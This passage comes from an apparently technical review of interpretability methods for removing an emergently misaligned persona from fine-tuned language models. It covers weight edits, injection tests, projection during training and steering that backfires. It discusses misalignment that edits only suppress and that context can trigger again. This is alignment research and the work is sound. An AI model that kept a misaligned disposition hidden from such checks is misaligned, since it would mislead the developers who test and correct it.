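Routes can also cancel each other out. If one route adds 4 units of trait signal and another removes 4, changing either one alone has a large effect, but changing both has none. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore use the same replacement input for every route they change, so that routes that normally cancel still do. For a trait, this means taking all the replacement values from one run of the original model on a single text.

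### Choosing replacement values

The replacement determines what the test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small an unfinished range such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added random noise to the input of one early head, but stayed at 88.0% when they replaced that input with one from a prompt containing a different number. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the text contains a number, but not which number, which would explain why only the noise had much effect.

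Replacing a component's activation in the model organism with the original model's activation on the same text tests what fine-tuning changed. Taking the activation from an aligned answer instead also changes the content.

Conditional co-ablation was less sensitive to the choice of replacement values in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues repeated it with zeros, averages, outputs from other prompts, and random values with a matching mean and spread, ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

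These results may hold only for the text the researcher tested. A route that carries the trait on medical questions may do little when a user asks the organism what it would do as ruler of the world. Averaging can hide such differences, because a rise in the margin on one question cancels a fall on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute change for each example before averaging, and a researcher can do the same for each question.

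## Weight edits and training: checking that a trait has not formed again

A developer can make a lasting repair by editing a model's weights after training or by controlling what the model learns during training. In either case, the developer has to check that the trait does not return.

### When a weight edit equals every-layer ablation

Each attention or MLP layer ends by multiplying an internal vector z by an output matrix W. Some models also add a constant vector b, called a bias. The result goes into the residual stream. To stop the layer from writing along a unit trait direction v, the researcher replaces W with

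W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. The new write has no trait signal, whatever z is, because vᵀv = 1 and so

vᵀW′z = vᵀWz − (vᵀv)(vᵀWz) = 0.

Now let P stand for I − vvᵀ, the operation that deletes the component along v. Ablation after every write changes the stream from h to P(h + Wz + b). If h already has no trait signal, then Ph = h, and the new stream is

h + PWz + Pb.

A model with output matrix PW and bias Pb makes exactly this update without ablation. If the researcher also removes v from every token's starting vector, the edited and ablated models start from the same stream, so every component receives the same input and computes the same z in both. The two models then give the same logits apart from rounding, so comparing the logits is a useful check on the code.

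The equivalence no longer holds if the edit misses any source of trait signal. An unedited token vector with a signal of 2 carries that signal through every layer, and an unedited bias adds the same amount at every position. An adapter adds its own matrix to W, so the researcher has to edit the sum. Some models also rescale each component's output, coordinate by coordinate, before adding it to the stream, which can tilt an output that was at right angles to v slightly towards v.

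GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the tokens' starting vectors and the final scores. Editing that matrix also changes how the model computes scores from the final stream, so the researcher should edit a separate copy for the input.

Using a different direction at each layer also breaks the equivalence. Suppose the trait direction is (1, 0) at layer 20 and (0.8, 0.6) at layer 21. After the edit, layer 20 can still write (0, 5), which has a component of 3 along layer 21's direction. Ablating the stream at layer 21 would delete that component, but editing layer 21's matrices would not, because layer 20 wrote it. Deleting every layer's direction from all the matrices avoids this.

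### Three weight edits with little effect

Nadaf tried three weight edits, none of which covered the whole network. For two of them, he combined the persona directions from layers 18, 24 and 30 into one set of 12.

He used this set to edit the three published organisms. For each output matrix, he computed the change from fine-tuning, deleted the part along the 12 directions, and kept the rest. The full change had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 nats (units of natural log-probability) in each organism. The deletion did not reliably lower that margin in any organism by more than it weakened the bad advice the organism had learned to give.

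The deleted part was only 0.3% of the weight change. If this is a share of the squared entries, 12 random directions out of 5,120 would hold 0.23% on average, so the persona directions held only slightly more of the change than random ones would. The edit also removed only what fine-tuning had added, so the original weights still wrote along the persona directions.

Nadaf made another edit, to the original model, to test whether a misaligned disposition can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character. He estimated a direction for each and found that they barely overlapped. He then removed the overlap from the disposition's direction and deleted what remained from the output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23, while the margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. The edit was therefore not specific to misalignment, though he considers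 this the least powerful of his three tests.

### Testing an edit by injecting the trait

An edited model may behave well because the edit removed the trait or only suppressed it. To tell these apart, Nadaf paired the third edit with a test that measures how much of the persona direction a researcher must inject to bring the trait out. If the edit removed the trait, this should take a larger injection, and each unit injected should have less effect.

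He deleted the 12 directions from the six attention and MLP output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no misalignment training. He then added the leading persona direction to the residual stream at those layers, in both the edited and the unedited model. The dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length. The onset is the smallest dose that raises the misalignment margin by more than 4 nats above the same model's margin without injection.

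| Model | Direction injected | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, re-extracted after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The edited model needed the same dose as the unedited one and responded more strongly, with a slope ratio of 1.21 (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). The doses were 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a small shift in onset. The slope ratio is therefore the better evidence. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had cleared. He concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

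The same onset is unsurprising because the injection bypassed the edited matrices. The edit changed what six matrices write to the stream, but not how attention heads and MLPs read it, so they could still respond to an injected signal. Editing every output matrix would also leave the reading weights unchanged. It would stop later layers from amplifying the signal along the same directions, but the model could still fail the test without producing any trait signal itself. The test measures whether a model can still respond to the trait signal, which is a stricter standard than whether it still writes one.

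The slope could be steeper because some of the six matrices normally write to the stream in a way that partly cancels the injected signal, so deleting their writes would leave more of it there. Nadaf did not test this.

### Whether the trait was rebuilt

Most of the network could still write along the trait direction after the edit, so the 97% figure does not by itself show that the model rebuilt it. A 48-layer model has 96 output matrices, and the edit covered six. As an invented example, suppose each matrix wrote 0.1 units of trait signal. Editing six would lower the total from 9.6 to 9.0, while ablating the stream at layer 30 would delete everything written up to that point and leave about 3.5. This is one reason Nadaf's weight edits could do so little even though ablating the same layers during generation removed about a third of an organism's misalignment.

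The figure also describes only where the re-extracted direction points, not how large the difference between reckless and careful readings is. If an edit shrank that difference from (4, 0) to (0.04, 0), the re-extracted direction would still be (1, 0) and would lie entirely inside the cleared subspace. Anyone repeating this test should therefore report the size of the difference before and after the edit.

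The model was not trained after the edit, so it could not have relearned anything. If it rebuilt the direction, it must have done so through self-repair, with the other 90 matrices writing more along the subspace because the six wrote less. Comparing what those 90 matrices write in the edited and unedited models would show whether this happened, but Nadaf's injection test does not include that comparison.

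The evidence fits better with an edit that missed most of the trait. Nadaf says the edited directions overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. He found the edited directions in the model's representations as it read a description of a persona, then assumed the weights write the trait along the same directions. The organisms' weight changes are roughly a hundred times more concentrated in a different subspace, which he calls the write core and built from the changes themselves.

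Nobody has yet edited the write core after training, which would be the most informative next experiment. Results from constraining it during training are not very encouraging. When Nadaf stopped a fine-tune from writing into it, the judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request, with the margin for doing so dropping from 9.31 to 3.50.

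### Prompts that bring the trait back

An edited model might behave well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt suggests misbehaviour. Nadaf gave his edited model a prompt that presents bad behaviour as expected, without injecting anything. He reports in the main text that the misalignment margin rose above the onset threshold, but his table of conditions lists the onset as not reached. The table entry may mean only that an onset dose cannot be defined without a series of doses. Either way, the result is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

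The table also has no run of the unedited model with the same prompt. The prompt could raise the margin in any model, and only a larger rise in the edited model would suggest that the edit had made the trait depend on a trigger. In all his weight-edit experiments, Nadaf measured margins on fixed answers and generated no text, so it is not known whether the edited model would give misaligned answers.

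The concern itself is reasonable. Nadaf cites *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) as reporting the same pattern: an intervention hides misalignment until the context triggers it. A developer should therefore test an edited model on prompts that resemble its harmful training data as well as on general questions.

### Deleting the direction during training

Interventions during training have had much larger effects. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection also stops gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights, from passing back to earlier layers along directions in that subspace. He removed the projection before testing the model.

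| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Narrow-task adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace projected out of activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace projected out of activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Output matrices trained, no filter | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Output matrices trained, persona subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |

Misalignment stayed at zero at every checkpoint and was only 0.024% after a second pass through the data, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary fine-tune. The projection worked equally well on the extreme-sports data. By contrast, Nadaf cites two published methods that penalised the trait without blocking it completely, and in both cases training bypassed the penalty.

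The last column of the table shows narrow-task adherence, the share of answers on the training topic that give the bad advice the model was trained to give. It fell to zero, so the intervention seems to have stopped the model from learning its task at all. The measure is partly circular, because the judge scores adherence on the same alignment scale as misalignment. Any intervention that makes every answer well aligned must therefore bring adherence to zero. Nadaf says he cannot tell whether he blocked misalignment specifically or the ability to represent a bad character.

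Another possibility is that the model did learn the bad advice, but in a form that works only while the projection is on. Nadaf's table of results does not include a test of this model with the projection on. That test is worth running, because a model trained under an intervention could behave differently once a developer removes it.

Filtering the gradient had no effect, and the model still became misaligned. In these runs Nadaf trained adapters on the output matrices only, and removed the persona subspace from each update so that the adapters could not learn to write along it. The adapters may have written along other directions, which the original weights in later layers then turned into persona signal. Projecting the activations would block that route at the three layers, because it deletes the signal whichever component wrote it.

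When he instead kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned and adherence was 0.507. Writing along these directions can therefore produce some misalignment, but it is not the main way the fine-tune does so.

### Choosing the directions to delete

Casademunt and colleagues had used the same operation in a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the researcher finds candidate directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, interprets them, and projects out the unwanted ones throughout fine-tuning. The finished model runs without the projection. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

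According to Nadaf, the method needs directions from a model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned, whereas he took his from the original model. A developer could use his version before knowing whether a dataset causes misalignment, provided the same directions matter for that dataset.

Drake and Eberstadt tested a version with only one direction. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and deleted the direction in late layers during training. The share of misaligned answers was 4.75% without the deletion, 1.6% with it, and 4.4% when they deleted a random direction instead.

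The model also continued to write insecure code, at a rate of 8.0% compared with 10.4% for the random control. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that the projection can leave the narrow task intact, because code security is a separate measure from answer alignment. But it comes from one training run with a low starting rate.

### When steering away makes misalignment worse

Subtracting a direction during training can have the opposite effect to deleting it. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. One run reached 51.2%, which matches the 51% that Nadaf quotes. Subtracting a random vector of the same length produced 15.5% to 19.4% misaligned answers, so the increase was specific to the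 persona direction.

Their explanation is that the optimiser compensates for the steering. Training on the data teaches the model to give bad advice, and the persona signal helps it do so. If steering subtracts some of that signal, the weights have to produce more of it to fit the data equally well.

Suppose that the original model has no trait signal and that a signal of 4 fits the training data best. The table shows what fine-tuning would do under four conditions.

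| During training | Signal the weights learn to add | Signal once the intervention is off |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Add 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the signal completely | No pressure to add any | About 0 |

The second row reproduces the increase that Drake and Eberstadt found, assuming they switched the steering off before testing the model. They do not say whether they did. A direct test of the explanation would be to measure the trait signal in the finished models without steering. If the explanation is right, the signal should be higher in the model trained with steering than in the one trained without.

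Another of their measurements fits this account less well. In the finished 7-billion-parameter medical model, trained without steering, moving the activations along the persona direction hardly changed the training loss, so restoring the direction would seem to reduce the loss very little. The account could still be right, because training tends to stop where small movements no longer reduce the loss, even along directions the model uses.

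The third row is preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors*. The researcher adds the bad trait's vector during training, so training pushes the weights less toward producing the trait, and stops adding it when training ends. Drake and Eberstadt describe their result as the mirror image of this method.

They also steered a model towards the persona direction while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with a random vector. They take this as evidence that pushing activations along the direction cannot by itself install the trait. The table gives a simpler reason to expect this result: the steering supplies the signal, so the weights need not learn it. Models of this size also show little misalignment after training on insecure code, so the experiment was unlikely to distinguish the two explanations.

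Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. Their experiment supports this for subtraction, but Nadaf projected out his subspace while training on openly harmful financial and sports advice and found no misalignment. We would expect this difference from the table, because the optimiser can restore the signal after a subtraction by adding more, whereas a projection deletes whatever the optimiser adds. The experiments also differed in model size and in whether they trained all the weights or only adapters, so a direct comparison in one model is still needed.

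### Optimiser compensation is not self-repair

Drake and Eberstadt use "compensation" for a change in the weights that builds up over many training steps, whereas self-repair happens with the weights fixed.

To separate self-repair from the effects of training, a researcher can apply the same subtraction to the original model and to saved checkpoints from the training run, and record what each component writes along v. A response already present in the original model is self-repair, while one that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint comes from training. The researcher should also run each checkpoint without the subtraction, because the weights may have learned to write extra trait signal even when nothing is subtracted.

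A model trained under an intervention could also develop backup components that respond only when the signal is missing. These would show up as self-repair in the finished model. None of the training experiments described here tested for this.

### Checking a permanent edit

If every output matrix has been edited, the first check is whether the products vᵀW′ and vᵀb′ are zero for every layer and every token's starting vector has a trait signal of zero. The trait signal should then be zero after every layer when the edited model runs on fixed text. If it is not, the edit missed something, which is enough to explain the signal without assuming that the trait has formed again.

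Further training can undo even a complete edit. If G is the gradient for an edited matrix and η is the size of the training step, a simple update gives

W″ = W′ − ηG, so vᵀW″ = −ηvᵀG.

During later training, the edited matrix starts writing along v again unless the gradient has no component in that direction. Reapplying the projection after each step would prevent this, but Nadaf's results with a gradient filter suggest that it might not prevent misalignment. However, the original weights in his experiment could still write along the persona directions. Combining a complete edit with a filter during later training would prevent that, but he did not try it.

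A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model can test whether the trait re-forms. The developer gives the edited model and the original, which never had the trait, the same further training, first on harmless data and then on small amounts of harmful data, and measures misaligned answers and the trait signal at regular intervals. If the edited model becomes misaligned on harmless data alone, or after fewer harmful examples than the original needs, the edit has left something behind that training can reuse. If both need about the same number of harmful examples, the edited model is no easier to misalign than the original, at least with that data.
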